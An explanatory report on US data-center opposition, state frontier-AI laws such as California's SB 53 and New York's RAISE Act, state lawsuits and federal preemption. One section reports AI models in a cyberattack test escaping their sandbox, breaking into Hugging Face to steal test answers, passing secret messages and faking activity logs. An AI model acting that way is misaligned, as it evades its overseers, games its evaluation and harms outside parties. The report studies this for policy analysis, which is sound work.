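The jump from 20 projects to 75 in the same quarter comes largely from delays. The larger total counts a project delayed by a few months the same as one that was cancelled. The totals also depend on someone's judgment about why a project ended. The largest cancellation in Heatmap's count was Project Jarvis, a campus near Port St. Lucie, Florida, that would have used up to one gigawatt, enough for a mid-size city. The developers had offered to supply their own water and hide the buildings from the road. They lost a planning board vote in October 2025 but did not withdraw until February 2026, after Governor Ron DeSantis proposed AI regulation, so local opposition may not have been the only reason.

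Relae's count gives clearer evidence that local governments used their legal authority to stop projects. They formally denied seven of the 16 projects and stopped four more with zoning bans, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Developers withdrew the other five.

The dollar values are the least reliable part because they include projects that have been announced but may never be built. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) note in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that by April large users had asked to connect more than 410 gigawatts to the Texas grid, nearly five times the state's record demand. Most of those projects would never have opened, even without local opposition.

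### The ballots of November 2026

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers on 3 November, and all but one went against the industry. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, a fortieth of what Project Jarvis would have used. Granville, Piqua and three other communities approved outright bans. The Blade's *Ohio voters reject large data centers in all 10 communities* (2026) reports that a ban passed in every Ohio community that voted on one.

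Ohio's local governments had adopted 125 data center moratoria before the election, according to *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026).

The near-unanimous result overstates the opposition somewhat, because opponents were most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where they were already strong. But opposition extended beyond those towns. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

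Some of the measures, including several in Illinois, are advisory and have no legal force. Redbud Consulting's results tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, lists these along with bans and zoning referendums. An advisory vote can still worry a council member who wants to be re-elected. Binding measures are harder for a company to get around, since a council usually can't negotiate away a ban that voters passed, but a state legislature usually can override one. Lawrence (2026), in *Data centers on more than 3 dozen local ballots*, expected the results to influence state policy and local authority in 2027.

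### Manassas, where residents won

The Prince William County board in Virginia approved rezoning for a 2,100-acre data-center complex beside Manassas National Battlefield Park in December 2023, after a hearing that ran for more than 24 hours. The board's chair had already lost a primary to an opponent of the project, and a new board took office a few weeks after the vote.

Residents sued, and in August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning because the county hadn't properly advertised the hearing. The developers could have appealed, started again or waited for friendlier officials, and they kept fighting for a time. In July 2026 one of them, QTS, abandoned the project after more protests and legal challenges, according to S&P Global. Compass, the other main developer, also withdrew.

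The residents beat their county board and two large developers with a rule about public notice. A lawsuit like this works well for stopping a project but is much less useful for getting conditions placed on it, because the judge could only decide whether the rezoning was valid.

### Saline, where the project went ahead

In September 2025 the elected board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted 4–1 against rezoning farmland for a data center that Oracle and OpenAI planned to use. Fortune incorrectly describes this as a vote by residents. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a lawful use of land.

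The township has only a few thousand residents. Its board faced a long case against a company with far more money, and it settled the following month. The settlement allowed Related to build, but the company agreed to limits on noise and water use and to pay about $14 million for uses including local fire departments and farmland preservation. In December the state's utility commission approved the contracts for the site's electricity, over the attorney general's objections to the fast-track process. Fortune reports that the project will cost $16 billion and that construction began within weeks of the local vote.

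The township got something, since Related would presumably have preferred to pay nothing, but $14 million is less than a tenth of 1% of the project's cost, and the township had wanted no data center at all. Other developers have noticed that suing can work. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that they are fighting refusals and have begun to win.

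### Noise, water and bills, but not models

No community appears to have obtained a condition on how a company trains or uses its AI models. According to Data Center Watch's September briefing, local governments are writing rules about siting, setbacks from the road, noise, electricity, water, environmental review and infrastructure. The ballot topics it lists also include voter approval of new projects and financial guarantees for tax abatements. The Saline settlement likewise has no conditions on AI models, even though OpenAI is one of the companies behind the project.

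Residents mostly haven't used their control over data centers to ask for changes to AI itself. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the November votes against data centers to anger over utility costs and pollution. Companies do make concessions on those issues. Microsoft spent $31 million on a water-recycling plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it back to the city for $10 a year, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. In January 2026, Microsoft also promised to pay the full cost of its data centers' electricity and to stop asking towns for property-tax breaks. Giving up tax breaks it used to request is good evidence of local leverage, although President Trump had also been pressing the industry about electricity bills.

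A county that tried to set conditions on AI models would run into several problems. Suppose it demanded that an independent auditor test any model trained at a new data center before the model's release. The county couldn't easily put this in a permit, because the danger from a model has nothing to do with how the land is used. It could put the demand in a community benefit agreement, but the company negotiating that agreement is often a developer that will rent the building to someone else. The developer Related, for example, doesn't train OpenAI's models and can't promise how OpenAI will test them.

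Even if OpenAI signed, it could train the model in Texas and use the new building only to answer customers' questions. The county couldn't detect this without the company's internal records. A state could go further because it can regulate both the building and the developer. New York has a law on frontier developers and, since 14 July, a pause of up to a year on large data centers, but it apparently hasn't offered to relax one in return for concessions on the other.

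### Can companies simply build elsewhere?

Companies can often get around local opposition to a data center. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers through satellite images and local filings, found that large companies buy land in several places at once. They also found that developers facing defeat often withdraw before the vote so that other counties can't cite a formal rejection, then move to a friendlier county or file a revised plan.

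In June 2026 the firm reported that its forecast of how much the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of the year had changed by only about 1% in six months. Most refusals had involved early proposals that had no equipment on order. Moratoria tended to be in places where companies planned to build little anyway. In Maine, for example, where the legislature passed a statewide ban that the governor vetoed, developers had planned less than five megawatts. CBRE counted a record 7,481 megawatts under construction in the main North American markets in the first half of 2026, up 24.8% from a year earlier.

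SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors and the industry, and was disputing rival estimates that half of 2026's capacity would be late or cancelled. Still, the construction figures support its main point about 2026, though they are much weaker evidence about later years. The firm says a data center can take more than four years from the purchase of land to delivery. A project that a county rejects in 2026 might not have opened until 2029 or 2030, so the rejection would hardly affect a forecast for the end of 2026.

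There are signs that local refusals could come to matter to AI companies. TechSpot reports that the projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026 amounted to more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. Companies can't easily avoid the problem by building abroad. Speakers at a September conference in Macau told Fortune (2026) that demand also exceeded supply in Asia and that companies were meeting resistance in many parts of the world.

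Opposition can also slow a serious project without stopping it. Oracle's Project Jupiter in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is part of Stargate, the company's data-center program with OpenAI. The county supported the project with a large tax break, so opponents turned to other agencies. The state's environment department received about 7,155 comments on the air permits, ordered a public hearing and postponed its decision by three months. Oracle replaced its planned gas turbines with cleaner fuel cells, which still needed a new gas pipeline. The State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission opened a full review. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029.

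A two-year delay at one data center campus is a serious setback, and many such delays would limit how much computing power AI companies have. That would give communities leverage over how fast companies develop AI, but little over how they develop it. A county's refusal to allow a data center hurts a company that tests its models carefully as much as one that doesn't, so it gives neither a reason to test more.

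## What have US states required of frontier developers?

States can influence how companies test their AI models by passing laws about testing. California's SB 53 has applied to frontier developers since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. An Illinois law, which requires independent audits, also covers safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

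The California and New York laws mostly require disclosure. According to an official analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 makes developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks but "does not prescribe any particular standards". Each company still decides how safe its models have to be.

### Who has to comply

Both laws count a company as a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros). This would take about four months on 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 calculations a second. New York's law excludes companies that only use another company's model or build products on it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

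Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers, as do all its fines. A startup that had raised $3 billion from investors but had no revenue could train a model as powerful as OpenAI's, but California would require little more from it than a basic description of the model at release and reports of serious incidents. The law sets no fine for a startup that fails to provide these.

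The laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

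### What developers must publish and report

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and follow it. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten topics for the framework, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside testers. A company that rarely uses outside testers can apparently comply by saying so in its framework.

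Once a company publishes its framework, the promises in it become enforceable. If the framework commits the company to testing whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, skipping the test breaks the law. The company can weaken the promise but must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part, though it can redact trade secrets and security details. For models it uses only internally, the developer must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the alternative schedule, while in New York the state has to agree to it.

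Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The New York State Senate (2026) published the replacement text in January, and Hochul signed it in March. (Both states' laws are weaker than earlier versions, which Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, and Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attribute largely to pressure from the technology industry.)

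The main remaining differences concern speed, fines and staffing. The New York fines come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
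| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who enforces the law | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office |

Large developers will pay fees to cover the New York office's costs, according to BillTrack50 (2026), a site that tracks legislation. The fees make the office less dependent on the state budget, but officials may hesitate to anger the companies that fund them.

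### The incident that California's law missed

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It confined them to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The models exploited an unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible.

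On 10 August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

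In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) thought the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to satisfy. They also noted in July that the public didn't know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, provided better evidence. Mission Local reports that the models had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the case for a mandatory report stronger than it was when the state official spoke, though OpenAI's lawyers could still dispute the last condition.

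The state would have learned very little from a report anyway. A report has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and a note on whether the company was using the model internally. Reports are also exempt from California's public-records law. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so their laws have the same gap.

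California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated OpenAI without an SB 53 report. He served the company with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) had announced its own subpoena over the same incident. Alabama's subpoena matters politically because the state's government is Republican and Trump has opposed state AI regulation.

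Apparently, no state had fined a developer under a frontier AI law by early December 2026, perhaps because the companies are obeying, but California has little basis for saying so. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### California's next steps

The incident changed the politics in California. In August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

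Newsom also signed two laws on AI auditors that month. SB 813 sets criteria for organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from doing certain audits starting in 2029. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own system before national and international standards were ready. Neither law appears to require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

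On 18 November the state published recommendations that go much further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists state safety standards, mandatory outside testing during training and before release, and power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Unlike SB 53, these powers would let California overrule a company's judgment about its own model. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

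### What a violation costs

The expected cost of breaking a law is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of about $500 million, the threshold for counting as large, hides a reportable incident. If there is a 10% chance that California finds out and wins the maximum fine of $1 million, the expected cost is $100,000, or 0.02% of the company's annual revenue.

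Better detection would not help much, because the fines are small relative to revenue. Even if California were certain to catch the company, the $1 million fine would equal about 17 hours of its revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, that fine would equal 26 minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation would equal about 79 minutes.

A company would compare the fine with what it gains by breaking the law. If a promised safety test would delay a product that earns $5 million a week by one week, skipping the test is worth up to $5 million. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. A company could commit several violations, for example by skipping the test and then publishing a false account of it, but it would take five maximum fines to cancel the gain.

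### Why a company might comply anyway

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A lie about safety can cost a company far more than the fine, which is capped at $1 million, because it can also lead to lawsuits under other laws without that cap. Investors can sue a publicly traded company if it misled them and its shares fell when the truth came out. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. If a company worth $1 trillion lost 1% of its value over a false safety report, its shareholders would lose $10 billion.

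Published frameworks also help people who sue over injuries. Private citizens can't sue under SB 53, since only the attorney general can collect its fines. But the law leaves other legal duties in place, so a victim can still sue for negligence. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, the victim's lawyers could ask for the company's test results and compare them with what it published. A jury may find it easier to decide whether a company broke a promise than to settle a technical argument about how much testing is enough.

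Employees could expose violations as well. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish certain staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general. If one of them sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove it would have acted the same way without the report. This protection covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a hidden incident would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

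SB 53's protection also depends on whom the employee tells. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) relays a report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't mention outside evaluators, so it probably would not have protected these employees if they did what OpenAI alleged.

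Reputation matters too, though its effect is harder to estimate. A bank or hospital might drop a developer that hid a serious incident, and researchers who care about safety might leave the company. But customers can react only to what they find out, so the weak incident reports are a bigger problem than the low fines.

### How one state's rule can become a national standard

A state's rule can change what companies do in other states. Carmakers have often sold cars built to California's emissions standards elsewhere, because designing two versions costs more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described the same process for the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* and argued that five conditions make it likely.

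The market must be so large that leaving it would cost more than complying. The government must be able to enforce its rules, and those rules must be stricter than other governments' rules, because a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the rest. The rules must also apply to something that can't move abroad, such as consumers. A bank may move abroad if a country taxes its profits, but a toy safety rule applies to any company that wants to sell toys in that country. Finally, making different versions of the product for different places must be expensive.

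California meets most of these conditions. It has about 39 million people, and OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. Moving their headquarters to Texas would not clearly free them from SB 53, because the law defines a frontier developer by the model it trains, not by where its offices are. California is weakest on enforcement capacity. The Office of Emergency Services handles wildfires and earthquakes as well as AI, and Bonta was still building a specialist AI program in February 2026, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

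New York State has about half as many people as California, but many of them work for banks and insurers that AI companies want as customers. The Department of Financial Services already regulates those firms and since 2017 has required them to report many cyber incidents within 72 hours, so it has relevant experience. New York will also have the stricter deadline for reporting AI incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days. Once a developer can report to New York within 72 hours, it has little reason to take longer with California, so New York's deadline may end up determining how quickly developers report in both states.

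A single city rarely meets the conditions. New York City has a large enough market, but it has done little to enforce its hiring law, and the state can override the city's rules. A small city such as Bloomington doesn't have a large enough market.

The cost of making a separate version of a product for one state depends more on the rule than on the government. Training a frontier model is so expensive that no company would train a second one for California, and a safety test before release covers the same model everywhere. Rules on training and testing are therefore the most likely to spread beyond the state that passes them. But a company can easily show an age check only to users in one state, or send a confidential incident report only to that state's office. SB 53 requires reports but leaves most decisions about training and testing to the company, so it makes little use of California's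 strongest advantage, the ability to affect models used outside the state.

There is good evidence that other legislatures have copied California. Singer and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, that the law inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The evidence that companies follow California's rule where no law requires it is weaker, because the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, according to SB 53's introduction. The law gives California leverage mainly by making it harder for those developers to stop and by making less open companies publish more.

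### Suing AI companies under older laws

States can act against an AI company without a law about AI. Every state bans deceptive business practices, and its attorney general can sue a company that misleads customers. In most states the attorney general doesn't have to prove that the deception injured a particular person. A family that sues an AI company over a suicide has a harder task, because it must connect the death to the company's chatbot.

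In June 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states, according to Harvey. Florida sued the company that month, and eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people who were considering suicide or violence.

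OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. Apparently no court had ruled on the states' claims by early December. If OpenAI settles, it could agree to product changes that no legislature has required. In 1998 the big tobacco companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using cartoons in advertisements. The states reached that settlement only after years of lawsuits and the disclosure of damaging internal documents.

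The possible penalties are also much larger than under SB 53. California's unfair-competition law lets the attorney general seek up to $2,500 for each violation, and courts can count every misleading message separately. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under this law and a related one on false advertising, for misleading doctors and patients about pelvic mesh implants. The trial court had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation. At that rate, misleading one million ChatGPT users once each would cost $1.25 billion.

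The same statute covers harms that the legislators who wrote it never had in mind. In January 2026 Bonta cited it, along with laws on sexual images, in a letter demanding that Elon Musk's company xAI immediately stop its chatbot from producing sexualized pictures of people without their consent (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). Such a letter is only a threat to sue, but it can work quickly if the company expects to lose.

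California has additional leverage over OpenAI because the company began as a nonprofit and state attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object when it restructured in 2025, so it made commitments to both about safety oversight. California can't use charity law this way against a developer that has always been an ordinary business.

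Private groups have tried to use the unfair-competition law to stop frontier development. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits want the court to block further work on the most advanced models and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

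The nonprofits first have to show that they have the right to sue. Since 2004, this law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the conduct they object to. The California Supreme Court made that easier for organizations to show in 2023, when it ruled that a doctors' association could count the staff time it had spent responding to an insurer's policy as such a loss. Public Citizen could make a similar argument about its work on AI.

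Persuading a judge to halt an industry will be much harder. California courts can decline unfair-competition cases that would require them to make complex economic policy, and the companies are likely to argue that halting an industry is a decision for legislators. The executives' warnings help the nonprofits show that the danger is foreseeable, but a foreseeable danger isn't automatically an unfair business practice. Even without winning a halt, the nonprofits could benefit if the judge lets the case proceed to discovery, because the companies may then have to hand over internal documents about risks that SB 53 lets them summarize in their own words. In early December the case was three weeks old, and the court had apparently not ruled on any of these questions.

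## Can the federal government stop states and cities from regulating AI?

Congress could pass a statute that stops states and cities from regulating AI, but had not done so by December 2026. President Trump's administration has instead relied on lawsuits, threats to withhold money and pressure on Republican legislators. These have changed some state bills, but apparently no court has struck down a state AI law at the administration's request.

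### The moratorium that the Senate removed

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states and local governments from regulating AI for ten years. The provision, Section 43201(c), which Hung examines in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026), would have expressly preempted state laws, so the administration would not have needed to challenge them one by one. It contained no federal rules to replace them. Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the provision would have blocked, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

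Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband funds because they were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions that have little to do with money. Two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz, then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that opponents argued even this version would hurt consumers. Blackburn abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The vote understates support for the moratorium, because supporters such as Cruz voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed.

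House Republican leaders tried again in November with a plan to put preemption into the annual defense bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). They dropped the plan in early December, and Courier Newsroom reported that Trump was already promising an executive order.

### What Trump's executive order can do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department could already sue states, and the order gave it a dedicated group of lawyers but no new legal arguments.

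The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of their remaining broadband money, and other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants. A state that had already passed such a law could keep a grant by promising not to enforce the law while it received the money.

The order exempts child safety, data-center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI, but only from the legislation that Trump's advisers were to draft. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a state's child-safety law.

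The law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) put the broadband money at stake at $21 billion. States have a good argument that the administration can't attach AI conditions to it. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), a case about the drinking age, the Supreme Court held that Congress must state funding conditions clearly and that the conditions must relate to the purpose of the money. Congress provided these funds in 2021 to improve internet access and said nothing about AI laws. Trump's lawyers seem to have anticipated the objection, because the order requires the Commerce Department to explain how differing AI laws threaten broadband projects. But even with a good explanation, an agency generally can't add a condition that Congress did not authorize.

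States would have more trouble proving that the threat is coercive. Missouri stood to lose $900 million, according to *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, a newsletter from MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation. That would be a one-time loss equal to a little under 2% of the roughly $50 billion the state spends in a year. In *Dole*, the Court allowed a threat to less than half of 1% of South Dakota's budget. The Medicaid money in the 2012 case made up more than 10% of a typical state's budget every year.

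Federal threats can influence state legislation before any judge considers them. In Missouri, opponents of a bill on liability for harm from AI argued that it could cost the state broadband money. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee legislators gutted a bill on frontier models after the White House intervened. The Tennessee case is good evidence of leverage, because the legislators changed a bill they had been considering. But both states have Republican legislatures, whose members had reasons to please Trump besides the money. MultiState's other examples of direct political pressure are Florida and Utah, which Republicans also control. California, New York and Illinois kept their laws on frontier developers.

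On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative recommendations that Trump had ordered. It asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which would have no legal force unless Congress enacted it. Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the proposal, while lawmakers in states with AI laws criticized it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

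### Colorado gave way before a court ruled

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the only state law Trump singled out in the order. It required developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted that the order did not mention California's AI laws and expected the task force to make Colorado a priority.

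Trump objected that the act might force AI models to produce false results. Suppose a bank's model predicts defaults fairly well but rejects more applicants from one racial group. The bank might adjust the model to comply with the act, and the administration would regard the adjusted prediction as less truthful. Supporters of the act could answer that the original prediction was only a guess about each applicant, based on how other people had behaved.

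xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

Colorado had already been backing away from its AI act for two years, so this may be less of a victory for xAI and the administration than it looks. When Polis signed the original act in 2024, he published his reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. Businesses lobbied against it throughout. In August 2025, four months before Trump's order, the legislature postponed the start date from February to June 2026. Legislators therefore had until June to decide what to do with the act, whether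 or not anyone sued.

The suits probably made repeal more attractive, since the state would otherwise have had to pay to defend an act that its governor disliked, but they were probably not the main cause. The contents of the replacement don't show how much the suits mattered, because local businesses and xAI had wanted to remove much the same requirements.

Colorado's retreat also left the administration without a precedent. If a judge had struck down the act, the Justice Department could have cited the decision against other states. Legislators elsewhere know that Colorado backed down, but they don't know whether a similar law would survive in court.

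### The FTC's theory of deception

The administration still objected after Colorado replaced the act. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that criticizes the revised law, as PPC Land (2026) reported.

The FTC bases its argument on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. It reasons that users expect an AI system to try to give accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers those answers to satisfy a state law deceives its users and breaks federal law. The FTC (2026) concludes that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

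However, a company deceives users only if it misleads them, which it can avoid by telling them what it has done. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) acknowledges that truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent deception. The Colorado bank could adjust its lending model and say so on its application form. It would then obey both laws, so there would be no conflict that lets federal law override Colorado's.

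Field preemption doesn't help the FTC either, because the states' own bans on deceptive business practices have existed alongside the federal one for decades. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that often opposes regulation, told the FTC that implied preemption fits the agency's statute poorly. An analysis in Tech Policy Press (2026) found no serious argument for implied preemption in the proposal. State Attorneys General (2026) asked the FTC to abandon the proposal, partly because it assumes that a model's unaltered answers are neutral and reliable.

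The FTC's policy statement was still a proposal in late November, and even a final version would only announce how the agency reads the law. Courts would not have to defer to that reading, because a 2024 Supreme Court decision requires judges to interpret federal statutes themselves.

Trump's order also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. That standard could override state laws only if Congress has given the commission authority over AI, but the FCC regulates communications, such as telephone service and broadcasting. A bipartisan group of 23 attorneys general told the commission that it has no authority to preempt state AI laws, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor.

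### Minnesota kept its ban

Without the federal government, xAI brought the main challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools. Governor Tim Walz signed the ban on 6 May 2026. It applies to any website or app that lets users create realistic fake nude images of an identifiable person. The Next Web's *Judge denies xAI’s bid to block Minnesota’s ban on nudify apps* reports that only one legislator voted against the bill and that no other state had banned the technology outright.

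xAI sued in July, shortly before the ban took effect on 1 August. It argued that the ban violates the First Amendment because images are a form of expression and the state was restricting them by their content. It said the wording could cover harmless pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear. The company also objected to the penalties. TechSpot reports its estimate that a business whose users made 100,000 banned images would owe $50 billion, or $500,000 for each image.

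Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the ban on 31 July and refused again on 4 September, when he denied a preliminary injunction, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. To get a preliminary injunction, a company must normally show that it is likely to win the case and will suffer irreparable harm before the case ends. The judge also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest.

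Frank found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State". He cited the financial and psychological harm that fake images cause and thought xAI had waited too long to sue, as MPR News (2026) reported. He did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). Other states can therefore learn little from the ruling about whether similar bans are constitutional.

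xAI appealed the same day to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states. In February 2026 that court had refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, because the legislator who asked for the injunction had waited 16 months. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the court's view that the delay undercut her claim of urgency. xAI waited less than three months, so the earlier decision helps Minnesota but doesn't settle the appeal. The Eighth Circuit had apparently not ruled by early December.

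The ban has already had some effect. eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reports that xAI had changed its chatbot before Frank's September ruling, even though it was fighting the law in court. That is better evidence of state leverage than the near-unanimous vote.

### How far the First Amendment protects AI companies

xAI has asked the court to strike down Minnesota's whole ban before anyone has enforced it. The Supreme Court made this kind of challenge difficult in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). A company must show that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. In its reply to xAI, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) argues that the company has practically conceded that many applications are constitutional. A fake sexual image of a real child, for example, gets little or no constitutional protection. Even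 if the swimwear example troubled the judge, he could leave the ban in force and let xAI object if the state ever fined it for such a picture.

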